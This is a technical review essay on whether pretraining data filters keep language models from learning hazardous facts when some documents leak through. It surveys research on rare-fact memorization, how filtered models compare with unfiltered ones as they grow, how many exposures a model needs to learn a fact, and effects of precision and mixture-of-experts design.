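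Gemini 3 Pro had stored most of the rare facts too. It had stored 94.5% of the fifth of facts from the least-viewed pages, against 99.5% of the most-viewed fifth. The difference in retrieval was bigger. Without reasoning, the model could retrieve 63% of the rare facts it had stored, against 85% of the popular ones. Reasoning added 20 points for the rare facts. Multiplying these figures shows that the model could retrieve about 60% of all the rare facts without reasoning and nearly 80% with it.

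Calderon and colleagues suggest that models now fail on rare facts mostly because they don't retrieve what they have learned, whereas earlier researchers attributed such failures to missing knowledge. If that also holds for leaked documents, a developer who asks short questions with reasoning turned off will underestimate what the model has learned. But Wikipedia is an unusually favorable source, because developers value it and often repeat it in training. A fact from a little-read article may have appeared far more often in training than a fact in 20 leaked documents.

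The old forecasts have therefore done badly as predictions about obscure knowledge in general. Models with about a trillion parameters answer many questions of a kind that seemed to require vastly larger ones. However, none of the newer tests repeats the original questions with document counts, and training data has grown along with model size. When Kandpal and colleagues wrote, the largest models trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, while some recent ones have trained on more than 10 trillion. A fact with ten documents in an older corpus could easily have a hundred in a newer one. The developer with a leaky filter is comparing two models trained on the same 20 documents, so the progress of frontier models overstates the effect of size alone. Comparisons within a model family, such as Qwen3.5, are fairer, although the training data may still differ between sizes.

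### Flat lines may be the start of a curve

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, went further into the tail. The hardest of Li's 1,400 questions ask, for example, when an obscure institution was founded, or what a little-known computer scientist works on. Li sorted the questions into seven tiers using six models of increasing strength. A question is in the sixth tier if Gemini 3.1 Pro answered it and Kimi K2.5, with a trillion parameters, did not. It is in the seventh if all six models failed. Li then tested 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Average accuracy rose by about 16 points with each tenfold increase in size, but the gain differed greatly by tier:

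| Tier | 1 (easiest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points gained per tenfold increase in size | 7.2 | 14.4 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 22.4 | 7.7 | 2.2 |

Results on the seventh tier are the best current evidence for the view that some facts stay unlearned at any practical size. The typical model scored about 8% there and the best scored between 22% and 28%, partly through lucky guesses and a few questions that were too easy for the tier. No more than 15% of the models' answers about researchers with fewer than 50 citations were right.

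Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, found serious problems in the first version of this study. The code scored answers differently from the written description, and about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting these errors cut the estimated size of the top closed models from about 10 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion. Li conceded that the work had been premature, then changed the scoring and removed 89 questions. The figures above come from the revision. Every check by Sturb and LawrenceC still showed that, at a given size, open models from 2026 knew no more rare facts than those from 2023. Better training methods have greatly improved small models' reasoning but apparently done little for their knowledge of rare facts.

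Scores in the seventh tier are flat partly because of how Li chose the questions. If a question enters the tier because six models failed it, including some of the largest, then most models of similar size or smaller will fail it too. The sixth tier shows how risky it is to extend such a line. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 16.5% there without reasoning. At 7.7 points per tenfold increase, reaching 67% would take more than 10^18 parameters, which is close to the old extrapolation from BLOOM. GPT-5.5 scored 67%, and Li estimates its size at about 5 trillion. That estimate could be several times too high or too low, and GPT-5.5 may have had better training data, but neither could make the straight line fit.

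An S-shaped curve fits this pattern better. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from very broad to very narrow, and checked whether the references were real. For 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, they fitted

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is a curve that starts flat, climbs and flattens again near 1. The formula explained 60% of the variation across all 16 models and 74% to 94% within single families. On such a curve, the benefit of extra size is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the current quality. At a quality of 5%, a tenfold increase in size brings only about a fifth of the gain it brings at 50%. Slow progress near the bottom is therefore what one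 would expect from a model that has yet to reach the steep part, and it is weak evidence of a permanent limit.

Smith and colleagues motivate the curve with a simple picture of how a model stores facts. In this picture, the model holds more facts than it has dimensions, so the facts overlap and interfere with one another. A fact's signal grows with its frequency in the training text, and the interference shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of dimensions available for facts. The model can retrieve a fact when the fact's signal is stronger than the interference.

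This picture gives a rough idea of how far the exposure threshold might fall. If the signal is proportional to frequency, the threshold falls as 1/√N. If N also grows in proportion to the parameters, a model a thousand times larger needs about 32 times fewer exposures. But N may grow more slowly, and a measurement based only on model width suggests that it grows as the 0.4 power of the parameters. The threshold would then fall only fourfold. If a proxy's threshold is 200, the full model's would be about 6 in the first case and 50 in the second, and the 20 leaked documents fall between the two. Smith and colleagues say their data are consistent with this picture but don't prove it. Their test also let models choose which references to give, so it favored the best-known works on each topic.

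### How many documents really state the fact

The document counts from BLOOM may all be too high, because they can include documents that don't state the answer. For example, a ferry passenger list may name Ada Renwick and the bell's home, and perhaps the bell, without saying that she cast it. Kandpal and colleagues checked one relevant document for each of 300 TriviaQA questions. Only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something related. If the 33% share holds throughout, a question with 30 relevant documents has only about ten that state the answer, and models learn from roughly a third as many documents as the curves suggest.

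Page views are an even looser measure of how rare a fact is. Li found that models could supply the name of a prominent entity 73% of the time but its founding or opening year only 47% of the time, compared with 30% and 26% for obscure entities. Thousands of documents may name a famous bridge while very few say when it opened, so a question about a popular subject can test a rare fact.

In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a cutoff of 108 documents best separated the English facts that OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model, had learned from those it hadn't. This cutoff is a shaky estimate of the threshold for two reasons. The study counted documents in which two entities appear together, so the true number may be lower. And although the cutoff classified 82% of the facts correctly, the model had learned about 80% of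 them, so predicting that it had learned all of them would have been nearly as accurate.

The counting objection has some good replies. Kandpal and colleagues argue that their counts are accurate enough to reveal the relationship, and the retraining test supports them. If the error is about the same for every question, it shifts the curves for all model sizes equally, so the effect of size doesn't change. The counts can also be too low. An entity linker misses some names, and the team did not count BLOOM's non-English training documents. They measured how many of the counted documents were relevant, but not how many relevant documents they missed.

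Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, counted more strictly. They searched an open corpus of 97 million documents for each question, kept the results that contained the exact answer, and had a language model check whether the surrounding text answered the question. Most questions with at least one verified document had 20 or fewer. Models with 1.9 and 2.2 billion parameters were more than twice as accurate on questions with over 50 verified documents as on those with one to five. On the Natural Questions items with at least one verified document, the 2.2-billion-parameter models scored 27% to 28%. A 1.9-billion-parameter model scored about 1% on items with none, so guessing explains little of this accuracy. Even fairly small models therefore seem to learn some facts from a few documents, although the count drew on only 100 search results per question and must have missed statements that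 worded the answer differently.

The smallest models in that test, with 561 million parameters, correctly answered about 1% of the supported questions, however common the answer was. Gu and colleagues suggest that such models are too small to memorize the facts. But the models answered only about 2% correctly even when the prompt included a passage with the answer, so they could hardly answer questions at all. A developer whose proxy model scores zero should check that it can answer when given the document.

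Adjusted for the counting error, the BLOOM curve gives a rough estimate for the developer's 20 leaked documents. If one in three counted documents states the fact, 20 documents that state it correspond to about 60 counted ones. Interpolating linearly on the logarithmic scale between 25% accuracy at ten documents and 55% at 10,000 gives about 33% for the 176-billion-parameter model. Some of that accuracy comes from guessing, and trivia questions may be easier than technical ones. But a model may learn a hazardous method better from a document written to explain it than from a passing mention in a web page.

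A usable method also takes more than one fact. If a method required five facts, and a model had an independent one-in-three chance of knowing each, it would know all five only once in 243 cases. The chances are unlikely to be independent, because documents that explain one step often explain the others. The model may also not need all five facts, since a person may already know some of them. The view that no practical size is enough is therefore hard to defend for facts with 20 leaked documents each, though it is much more plausible for facts with one or two.

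## The view that filtering works better as models grow

Several teams have trained filtered and unfiltered models at a range of sizes and found that as the models get larger, the filtered ones fall further behind their unfiltered counterparts on the filtered subject. This seems to favor filtering. Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* makes the strongest case for this view, concluding that filtering becomes more effective with scale.

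### Removing medicine from small models

Rathi and Radford could not train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they instead removed a harmless subject, medicine, and tried to preserve the closely related subject of biology. They trained models at six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, on educational web pages. The amount of text grew in proportion to the number of parameters, from roughly 1 billion tokens to 36 billion.

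At each size they compared an unfiltered model with three filtered ones:

- Document filtering discards every document that a classifier judges to be medical.
- Loss masking keeps the document and lets the model use the medical tokens as context, but the training procedure makes no adjustment for predicting them. (Selective gradient masking, by contrast, trains a reserved set of parameters on the unwanted text.)
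- Token removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never processes it.

Filtering by token made a large difference because medical language is widely scattered, with about 77% of the documents containing at least one medical token. The document classifier discarded 18% of documents, but only half the tokens in those were medical, so it removed a lot of non-medical text and still left medical passages in other documents. At 521 million parameters, token filtering reduced the model's performance on biology less than document filtering did for the same reduction in its performance on medicine.

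The token labels came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many with a recognizable meaning. Rathi and Radford found 600 medical features. They labeled a token medical if at least two of these responded strongly to it, then extended the label to neighboring tokens with a weaker response. They used these labels to train a classifier small enough to run on the whole corpus. On web documents not used in training, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.894 for tokens, and a version for whole documents reached 0.941.

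### How to calculate compute slowdown

A difference in loss is hard to interpret by itself, because each further reduction takes more compute than the last. Rathi and Radford therefore convert it into compute. They plot the unfiltered models' medical loss against training compute, with both on logarithmic scales, and connect the points. For each filtered model, they find the compute at which an unfiltered model would have the same medical loss. The compute slowdown is the filtered model's compute divided by that amount. (The formula in their appendix is the other way up, but their headline figures follow this definition.)

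Here is an example with invented losses. Suppose an unfiltered model trained with 1 unit of compute has a medical loss of 4.00, and larger models do as follows:

| Training compute | Unfiltered loss | Filtered loss | Unfiltered compute for the same loss | Compute slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.60 | 4.00 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 | 3.24 | 3.80 | 3 | 33 |
| 1,000 | 2.92 | 3.60 | 10 | 100 |

The filtered model in the last row used 1,000 units to reach a loss of 3.60, which an unfiltered model reaches with 10, so its slowdown is 100.

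In the real experiment, slowdown rose with model size for both document and token filtering. At 1.8 billion parameters, it was about 30 for document filtering and over 7,000 for token removal. Compute grows roughly with the square of the parameter count when text grows in proportion to parameters, so a slowdown of 30 means the document-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. The model trained with token removal did about as well as an unfiltered one with 22 million. That is smaller than any model in the series, so the 7,000 figure seems to depend on extending the unfiltered curve below its smallest point. It is safer to read the figure as "thousands" than as a precise measurement.

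### What the largest models could answer

Loss may overstate how well token filtering works, because loss masking acts directly on what the loss measures. Rathi and Radford therefore also tested the 1.8-billion-parameter models on questions. All the filtered models scored around chance on two collections of medical exam questions, from India and the United States. They also scored around chance when Rathi and Radford compared the probabilities of the answers without listing the options. Scores on non-medical subjects hardly changed, although token filtering slightly lowered them in biology.

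Claude Sonnet 4 also judged the models' answers to common health questions. Answers from token-filtered models were three to four times less likely to be relevant or coherent than the unfiltered model's. They were also 10 times less likely to be correct according to the paper's text, or up to 20 times according to a figure caption. Document filtering had a milder effect. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the model trained with loss masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes, while the document-filtered model linked it to food.

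The smaller unfiltered models answered too poorly for the same tests to be useful, so the question results come from a single model size and the evidence for a trend with size comes only from loss. The 6.9-billion-parameter filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* also scored at chance on cloze questions, but that experiment also covered only one size. Neither experiment can show whether a filtered model's accuracy on factual questions stays at chance as the model grows.

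### Mistakes in the labels

Even the best token classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. To see how much further mistakes would matter, Rathi and Radford flipped some of its labels at random, in both directions, and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the result. If the classifier is right with probability a, and each label flips with probability r, the new error rate is

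1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

Flipping 5% of the labels, for example, raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%. The first additional errors reduced the compute slowdown the most. Once the error rate was high, further errors made little difference.

This part of the evidence fits the worry about leaked documents well, because the very large slowdowns depend on removing nearly everything, and a small increase in errors loses much of the benefit. But random flips are an imperfect model of a real filter, whose mistakes are not random.

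Rathi and Radford's remedy is a stricter threshold, which removes nearly all the medical text but also much of the harmless text that resembles it. They argue that a large enough model can still learn the harmless subjects from what remains because it is more sample-efficient. When they trained models of up to 521 million parameters at various thresholds, stricter filters brought the larger models closer to the goal of high medical loss and low loss elsewhere, but also made the models somewhat worse at everything. In the earlier example of 1,000 documents per fact, a threshold that raised recall from 98% to 99.9% would cut the leaked documents from 20 per fact to one.

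This argument relies on the same premise as the case for worrying about larger models. A model that can learn biology from the little biology left in its training data can presumably also learn more from the hazardous documents that the filter misses. Stricter filtering helps only if it removes a much larger share of the hazardous text than of the harmless text. Rathi and Radford ran this test with their best classifier, so it only indirectly supports their claim that a strict threshold can make up for a poor classifier.

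There is more direct evidence that a classifier doesn't need perfect training labels. Classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents were only slightly worse at identifying medical tokens. Filters built from these classifiers still worked, though their advantage grew more slowly with model size.

### Filters tested above 1.8 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues extended the comparison to 5 billion parameters. They trained the filtered models on web text, code, general scientific papers and virology, but excluded cybersecurity papers, nuclear physics papers, and code in the uncommon programming language Lisp. As model size increased, the unfiltered model matched the filtered model's final loss on the excluded subjects earlier in its training. The larger filtered models also recovered less of the missing ability when the team retrained them on a fixed sample of about half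 a million tokens per subject.

They plausibly suggest that a small model's progress on nuclear physics papers comes mostly from learning how English and scientific writing work, which it can learn just as well from other text. A large model trained on unfiltered data has already learned these things, so more of its further progress comes from learning nuclear physics itself. A model trained without the papers can't make that progress.

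The experiment is less informative about leaks, because Roland and colleagues removed text by its source. Nothing leaked from the excluded collections, so the filtered models could learn only what the general text contained about these subjects. They did test filtering with half the labels missing, but only at 400 million parameters. They also trained the 2-billion and 5-billion-parameter models only once each, and have not checked whether the trend continues at frontier scale. Their results support the trend for a nearly perfect filter but do not show whether it would hold for a leaky one.

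### A growing gap and growing knowledge

Larger models could still learn more from leaked documents even if all these results hold. Compute slowdown compares a filtered model with an unfiltered model of the same size, and the unfiltered model also improves with size, so slowdown can rise even while the filtered model improves. In the invented table above, slowdown rises from 10 to 100 while the filtered model's loss falls from 4.00 to 3.60, which means the probability it typically gives to the correct next token rises from 1.8% to 2.7%. The smallest filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1 unit of compute, and the largest as well as one trained with 10 units.

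The same point can be made with power laws. Suppose that with compute C, an unfiltered model's loss is A·C^(−a) and a filtered model's loss is B·C^(−b). The slowdown is then

(B/A)^(1/a) · C^(1 − b/a)

The slowdown from filtering grows with compute whenever the filtered model's scaling exponent, b, is smaller than the unfiltered model's, a. The filtered model's loss still keeps falling as long as b is above zero. Rathi and Radford observed both on medical text, where filtering made the exponent smaller. The filtered model would stop improving only if b were zero, and the slowdown would then grow as fast as compute.

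Document filtering's slowdown of 30 made the 1.8-billion-parameter model roughly equivalent, on medical text, to an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. If the slowdown rose to 1,000 for a model with 180 billion parameters, the filter would look over 30 times more effective, but the filtered model would be equivalent to an unfiltered one with nearly 6 billion parameters. A developer who cares about what the released model knows should worry about that increase, even though the relative measure would have improved.

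*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* reports that larger filtered models predicted viral proteins better than smaller ones but fell further behind unfiltered models of the same size. The team trained models to predict hidden parts of proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Every model processed the same number of tokens, so the amount of training data does not confound the effect of size. Loss on viral proteins fell with size in both groups, but it fell faster without filtering, and the gap widened from 0.006 to 0.173. On a test of predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, the rank correlation rose by 0.196 from the smallest to the largest unfiltered model and by 0.071 from the smallest to the largest filtered model.

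The team then retrained the filtered models on the missing viral proteins. After the same number of training steps, the larger models had improved more. But they needed more tokens to catch up with unfiltered models of their own size, because they started further behind. The team had expected them to need fewer.

They also compared two filters. One removed all the proteins labeled viral, and a broader one also removed about 1.9 million similar proteins from other organisms. This table shows how much each filter raised the loss on viral proteins:

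| Parameters | Viral proteins removed | Similar proteins removed too |
|---|---|---|
| 35M | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| 150M | 0.074 | 0.086 |
| 650M | 0.125 | 0.161 |
| 3B | 0.173 | 0.259 |

Leaving the similar proteins in the training data made little difference at 35 million parameters, but at 3 billion the narrower filter, which left them in, had a third less effect than the broader one. A developer who compared the two filters only on the smallest models would have concluded that the narrower one was good enough. The similar proteins are not viral, so they correspond only loosely to leaked documents, and the team trained just one model for each combination of size and filter. Still, this is some of the best evidence that larger models make more use of what a narrow filter leaves behind.

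### The trend may reverse

So far the gap between filtered and unfiltered models has grown with size, but Rathi and Radford warn that it might eventually shrink, which they term "U-shaped" scaling. The filtered model's relative performance would fall at first, then rise once models were capable enough to learn from the few samples the filter misses. They call for tests beyond 7 billion parameters.

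The gap between filtered and unfiltered models could grow with model size and then shrink. This is easier to see with fact accuracy than with loss, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Suppose there are 100 hazardous facts, and unfiltered models of four increasing sizes know 30, 80, 98 and 100 of them. Filtered models of the same sizes know 0, 3, 20 and 70. The gap is 30 facts at the smallest size, grows to 77 and then 78, and falls back to 30. A developer who tested only the two smallest sizes would see the filter rapidly becoming more effective, but the largest filtered model would know most of the hazardous facts.

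Rathi and Radford expect filtering to remain useful even then. They suggest that a model with little stored knowledge of a dangerous subject would have to reason about it at length, which would give monitoring systems more text to check for signs of a dangerous request. This would help only if the model writes its reasoning down and someone can monitor it, and the original developer can't ensure this once the weights are public.

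*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear whether larger, more sample-efficient models need increasingly extensive filtering. *DETER* (2026) combines filtering with training that suppresses medical knowledge. It suggests that filtering may become more important at larger sizes, because a large model may have room to keep medical knowledge despite the suppression. Its largest model had about 1 billion parameters, and it cautions that its trends may not extend to larger models or to hazardous subjects.

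*DETER* also reports that the largest filtered model matched the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers after retraining on only about 100,000 tokens of such papers, or about 100 documents of 1,000 tokens each. Concentrated retraining is very different from seeing a few documents scattered through pretraining, and the model may have learned the style and vocabulary of medical papers more than their facts. If so, part of the original gap in loss between the two models also reflected style and vocabulary, and a large slowdown is weaker evidence of missing facts than it appears.

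A reversal could also begin while the slowdown kept growing, because a few rare facts barely affect the average loss. To detect it, researchers would have to ask filtered models of different sizes about particular facts and know how many training documents state each one.

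## How many exposures a fact needs at different model sizes

All three views depend on how steeply the number of exposures a model needs to learn a fact falls as models grow. The developer with 20 leaked documents per fact needs to know whether a thousandfold increase in size lowers that number from above 20 to below 20.

Capacity and rate are easy to confuse. Capacity is the total information a model can store, usually given in bits per parameter. Rate is how much the model learns from each exposure, so a model with a higher rate needs fewer exposures to learn a fact. A model might have room for a billion facts and still need 500 exposures to learn each one.

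The threshold also depends on the accuracy required. Christoph and colleagues point out that there may be no clear moment when a model learns a fact, so they measure accuracy as a function of the number of encounters. The curve they fitted to their medium LLaMA model reaches 30% accuracy at about 6 sentences and 50% at about 110.

### How much a model can store

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the Port Ansel bell is equally likely to sound any of twelve notes, knowing the right one takes log₂ 12, or about 3.6, bits. A model that gives the right note a probability of one half has learned about 2.6 of those bits.

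The best-known estimates of capacity come from Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*. They trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on biographies of up to 10 million invented people. Each biography gave details such as a birth date, a university and an employer, in varied wording, and each person's details carried about 48 bits. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each person, regardless of the models' depth or width, but only about 1 bit after 100 exposures. The stored knowledge was also usable, since a model trained to answer questions about half of the people could then answer questions about most of the others.

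Later estimates of capacity vary. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured about 3.6 bits per parameter on random data, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 for random labels. These studies differ in material, length of training and definition of "stored", which probably explains most of the spread. In all of them, capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

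As the Wikidata estimate implied, 100 hazardous facts would take up almost none of this space, even in a small proxy model. If the proxy fails to learn them, the cause must be that it learns too slowly or that the rest of the training data competes with them.

Allen-Zhu and Li's figures are peak values, which a model reaches only when the dataset holds about as many facts as the model can store. They therefore don't show that a fact needs 100 exposures. A large model with a few leaked facts to learn might need far fewer.

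A fact could also need more exposures when the training data contains many other facts. In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li took seven eighths of the training tokens from biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom never appeared twice. With 100 exposures, the models stored 20 times less about the people of interest than they had without the extra text. With 300 exposures, they still stored three times less than they had from 100 exposures without it. The extra text did no harm when it instead described the same 1,000 people repeatedly. Evidently, the constant supply of new details slowed learning, and web text contains many of them.

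Some architectural choices affect how quickly a model learns facts but not how many it can store. Allen-Zhu and Li found almost no difference between architectures at 1,000 exposures. At 100 exposures, GPT-2-style models stored 1.3 times as much as LLaMA-style ones, because the LLaMA-style models used a gated MLP, a component that trains more slowly. On Wikipedia, however, Christoph and colleagues found that LLaMA models learned slightly more of the less frequent facts than GPT-2 models of the same size, so GPT-2's advantage may not carry over to natural text.

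### Why larger models memorize faster

Having more storage space doesn't obviously help a model learn more from each exposure. A larger model might seem to memorize a sentence faster because it already predicts English better and has less left to learn. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy removed this confound in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* by using 100,000 random 100-bit sequences, which have no patterns to learn.

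They ranked the sequences and drew each one for training with a probability proportional to 1/rank, so the tenth appeared a tenth as often as the first. This is a Zipf distribution, which also roughly describes how often words occur in text. With their settings, a 12-layer model trained on the most common sequence about 4 million times and on the rarest about 40 times. They also trained single-layer models, which are easier to analyze. They counted a sequence as memorized once the model predicted 90% of its bits correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

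Capacity again grew in proportion to parameter count, at roughly 0.5 bits per parameter for the one-layer models and 1 for the 12-layer models. Larger models also needed fewer exposures to memorize a sequence. The sequences were random bits with no grammar or meaning, so a better grasp of language cannot explain this.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call meta-memorization, in which memorizing many sequences makes a model better at memorizing new ones. To test this, they replaced all the sequences with fresh random ones after 40,000 training steps. Accuracy immediately fell to chance, but it recovered much faster than it had risen at the start of training, for common and rare sequences alike. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorized some of the new sequences after a single presentation. Before the switch, the fastest cases among the largest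 one-layer models had taken two. Most sequences took more presentations than these best cases.

The speed-up follows a power law. If n is the number of presentations that a sequence of rank k needs, then

n ∝ k^(−α)

with α about 0.7 in the 12-layer models and 0.85 in the one-layer models. In a 12-layer model, a sequence ten times rarer than another therefore needs only about a fifth as many presentations. It takes about twice as long to reach 90%, and by then the model has had more practice.

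From this, Nguyen and colleagues worked out how much the rate improves during training. They assume that each presentation adds some number of bits, r(t), that depends only on the training step t, and that the model has memorized a sequence once these add up to 100. If r(t) grows as t^β, the Zipf frequencies imply that

β = α / (1 − α)

which gives about 2.3 for the 12-layer models and 5.7 for the one-layer models. With β at 2.3, doubling the length of training makes each new presentation about five times as effective.

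The exponent α was the same for all sizes within each type of model, but the power law extended further in larger models. In a small model, the number of presentations stops falling at a fairly common sequence, while in a larger model it keeps falling into rarer ones. On this account, small and large models improve with practice in the same way, but large ones keep improving for longer.

The fitted exponents are less certain than they look, because a slow start to training could account for much of the pattern. Suppose a model could memorize nothing for its first 10,000 steps and could then memorize anything immediately. Common sequences would have appeared many times by then and rare ones only a few times, so n would fall in proportion to 1/k, which is an α of 1. The fitted values of 0.7 and 0.85 are close to that. The switch test is better evidence because it starts with a model that is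 already past the slow start.

Further experiments on the one-layer models suggest that, with practice, their attention heads learn to describe any sequence in a form that is easy to store. A transformer's attention heads gather information from earlier in the text, and its feed-forward layers then process it. Nguyen and colleagues took a model trained on the second set of sequences and restored its feed-forward layers from before it switched to that set. The model recalled the first set better than chance, so those layers had stored at least some of the sequences. When the team froze the attention heads and trained only the feed-forward layers on new sequences, larger models did better, as did models that had trained longer beforehand. A larger model has more or wider heads, so it can pass on a fuller description.

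If pretraining on text gives the same kind of practice, a large language model would already be practiced at memorizing by the time it reaches most of its leaked documents. But the random sequences differ from leaked documents in other ways. They all had the same length and format, so the practice matched the test exactly. Predicting random bits is also verbatim memorization, so it is little evidence of whether a model can answer a question in new words. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that real models have to balance memorizing against learning general patterns, and that this could strengthen or weaken the effect.

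### Sixteen exposures for a small model, two for a large one

The clearest measure of how exposures trade off against parameters comes from a search engine. In *Octen-WebGR*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer a search query by writing a two-part code for the right web page. Given "port ansel ferry times", for instance, the model would have to write the code for the ferry company's timetable. It has no list of pages to search, so it must learn during training which page each query leads to.

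In one experiment, they trained five models from the Qwen3 family, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, on exactly two exposures to each pair of a query and a page. All the models had first learned the task on other pages. The team then measured how much training had raised the log-probability of the right code. On a set of 8 million pages, the results were:

| Parameters | Average gain in log-probability | The right code became more likely by a factor of |
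|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 1.5 | 4 |
| 1.7B | 2.0 | 7 |
| 4B | 3.7 | 40 |
| 8B | 4.6 | 100 |
| 14B | 5.5 | 245 |

The gain per pair hardly depended on whether the models learned 2 million pages or 32 million. It depended on model size.

Xu and colleagues then gave the smallest model more exposures on the set of 32 million pages. With two exposures, it ranked the right page first for 20.5% of the pairs it had trained on. With 16, it did so for 67.4%, slightly more than the 64.3% that the 14-billion-parameter model reached with two. It also stored more information, rising from 0.19 to 0.69 bits per parameter. The smallest model was therefore well below its capacity at two exposures, and it scored low because it learned little from each exposure.

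An eightfold increase in exposures thus made up for a 23-fold difference in size. If the threshold T falls as a power of the parameter count P, this corresponds to

T ∝ P^(−0.66)

and a tenfold increase in size would cut the threshold to between a quarter and a fifth.

The two models scored equally only on queries they had trained on. Repetition taught the small model those queries but little about the pages. On queries that Xu and colleagues held out of training, the small model scored 17.9% after two exposures and 14.5% after 16, barely above the 13.7% it scored before training on any of these pages. The large model scored 22.1% after two exposures.

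Varied wording largely solved this problem. For pages with enough different queries, the team gave the small model either the same two queries eight times each or 16 different queries once each. Accuracy on held-back queries reached 18.6% with the two repeated queries and 30.6% with the 16 different ones. Allen-Zhu and Li report a more extreme case, in which models that always saw a person's biography in the same words memorized it but could answer almost no questions about it, even after further training on how to answer such questions. Wei and colleagues found a similar benefit from paraphrases.

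This study's results may not carry over to pretraining. The Qwen3 models were already pretrained, and the larger ones may have known more about the web to begin with. The table of gains corrects for this by subtracting each model's starting point, but the percentages do not. The models also trained only on page codes during the experiment, so hardly any unrelated text came between exposures. Optimizer settings also affected the results, and these usually differ between proxies and full-sized models. Doubling the batch size (the number of examples used for each update) and increasing the learning rate to match raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 37.9% to 43.5% with no extra exposures.

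### Lower precision raises the threshold

Two models of the same size can also have different thresholds. To save computation, developers have begun to train models with 4-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) tested how this affects rare facts. They again used invented biographies, with people who appeared 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 times. The model had about 40 million parameters. In some runs it trained only on biographies. In others, Lu and Zhang scattered the biographies through a billion tokens of educational web text, where they made up 7.2% of the tokens. They gave the model the start of a sentence, such as the words before a person's employer, and checked the first token of its answer.

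With Nvidia's 4-bit format, the model needed 1.32 times as many exposures as with 16-bit training to reach the same accuracy when trained on the biographies alone, and 1.52 times as many when the biographies were mixed into web text. Its final loss on held-out text was only 0.5% worse in the first case and 2% worse in the second. A 4-bit model would learn about as much from 20 exposures as a 16-bit model learns from 13 to 15.

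As usual with rare facts, the difference barely shows up in the average loss. In the runs on biographies alone, low precision raised the loss on the facts themselves by 0.32 when every fact was weighted equally, but by only 0.04 when facts were weighted by how often they appeared, because both models had already learned the frequent facts.

Rounding numbers to 4 bits adds noise to the gradients, which slows learning in two ways. The optimizer divides each adjustment by the recent typical size of the gradient, so noisy gradients lead to smaller adjustments. Noise also makes up part of each adjustment, so less of the adjustment comes from the document. Lu and Zhang separated the two effects by adding artificial noise at twice the usual level. The slowdown from smaller adjustments faded as training went on. Noise within the adjustments caused about two thirds of the slowdown at the end, and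 a higher learning rate did not remove that part of the slowdown.

Nvidia's published recipe for 4-bit training, adapted to these small models, closed 60% of the gap in loss but only 42% of the gap in the number of exposures a fact needs (on a logarithmic scale). A developer who checked only the loss would overestimate how much the recipe narrowed the gap in exposures.

In the web-page study, precision has a much smaller effect than model size. It still matters for testing a filter, because a 4-bit proxy model would make the filter look slightly better than a 16-bit one would.

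More important for the question of leaked documents, both the 16-bit and 4-bit models rarely learned facts with eight or fewer exposures in web text, and their accuracy rose from 20% to 80% between about 10 and 100 exposures. This suggests that 20 exposures are enough for even a tiny model to begin learning a fact. But the conditions were favorable, because every biography used the same few sentence patterns, the test reused one of them, and the model trained on more than a million biographies.

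### Which parameters count in a mixture-of-experts model

Some large models are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Such a model might have a trillion parameters in total but only 50 billion active on any one token. The proxy is probably a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, so the developer has to decide whether to compare its size with the large model's total or active parameter count.

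The number of facts a mixture-of-experts model can store depends more on its total parameters than on how many are active at a time. Allen-Zhu and Li tested models with 32 experts per layer that used less than a tenth of their parameters at a time. Per total parameter, these models stored only 1.3 times less than dense ones after 1,000 exposures, and 1.5 times less after 100. Li found the same tendency for real facts in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, where total parameters explained 67% of the variation in factual accuracy among mixture-of-experts models and active parameters explained 41%.

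The evidence on how fast models learn is less consistent. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) reports that a model with 32 experts may acquire a tenth as much knowledge as dense models from 100 exposures, the setting he uses to represent rare facts. He says these models generally learn slowly. The penalty reported a year earlier was only 1.5-fold, perhaps because the models or their training differed. He recovered at least half of the loss by adding small components that pass information between neighboring tokens, so slow learning may depend on details that developers can change.

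If a tenfold penalty applies per total parameter, it would nearly cancel the benefit of the extra experts. A mixture-of-experts model with about ten times as many total parameters as active ones would then learn rare facts about as well as a dense model of its active size.

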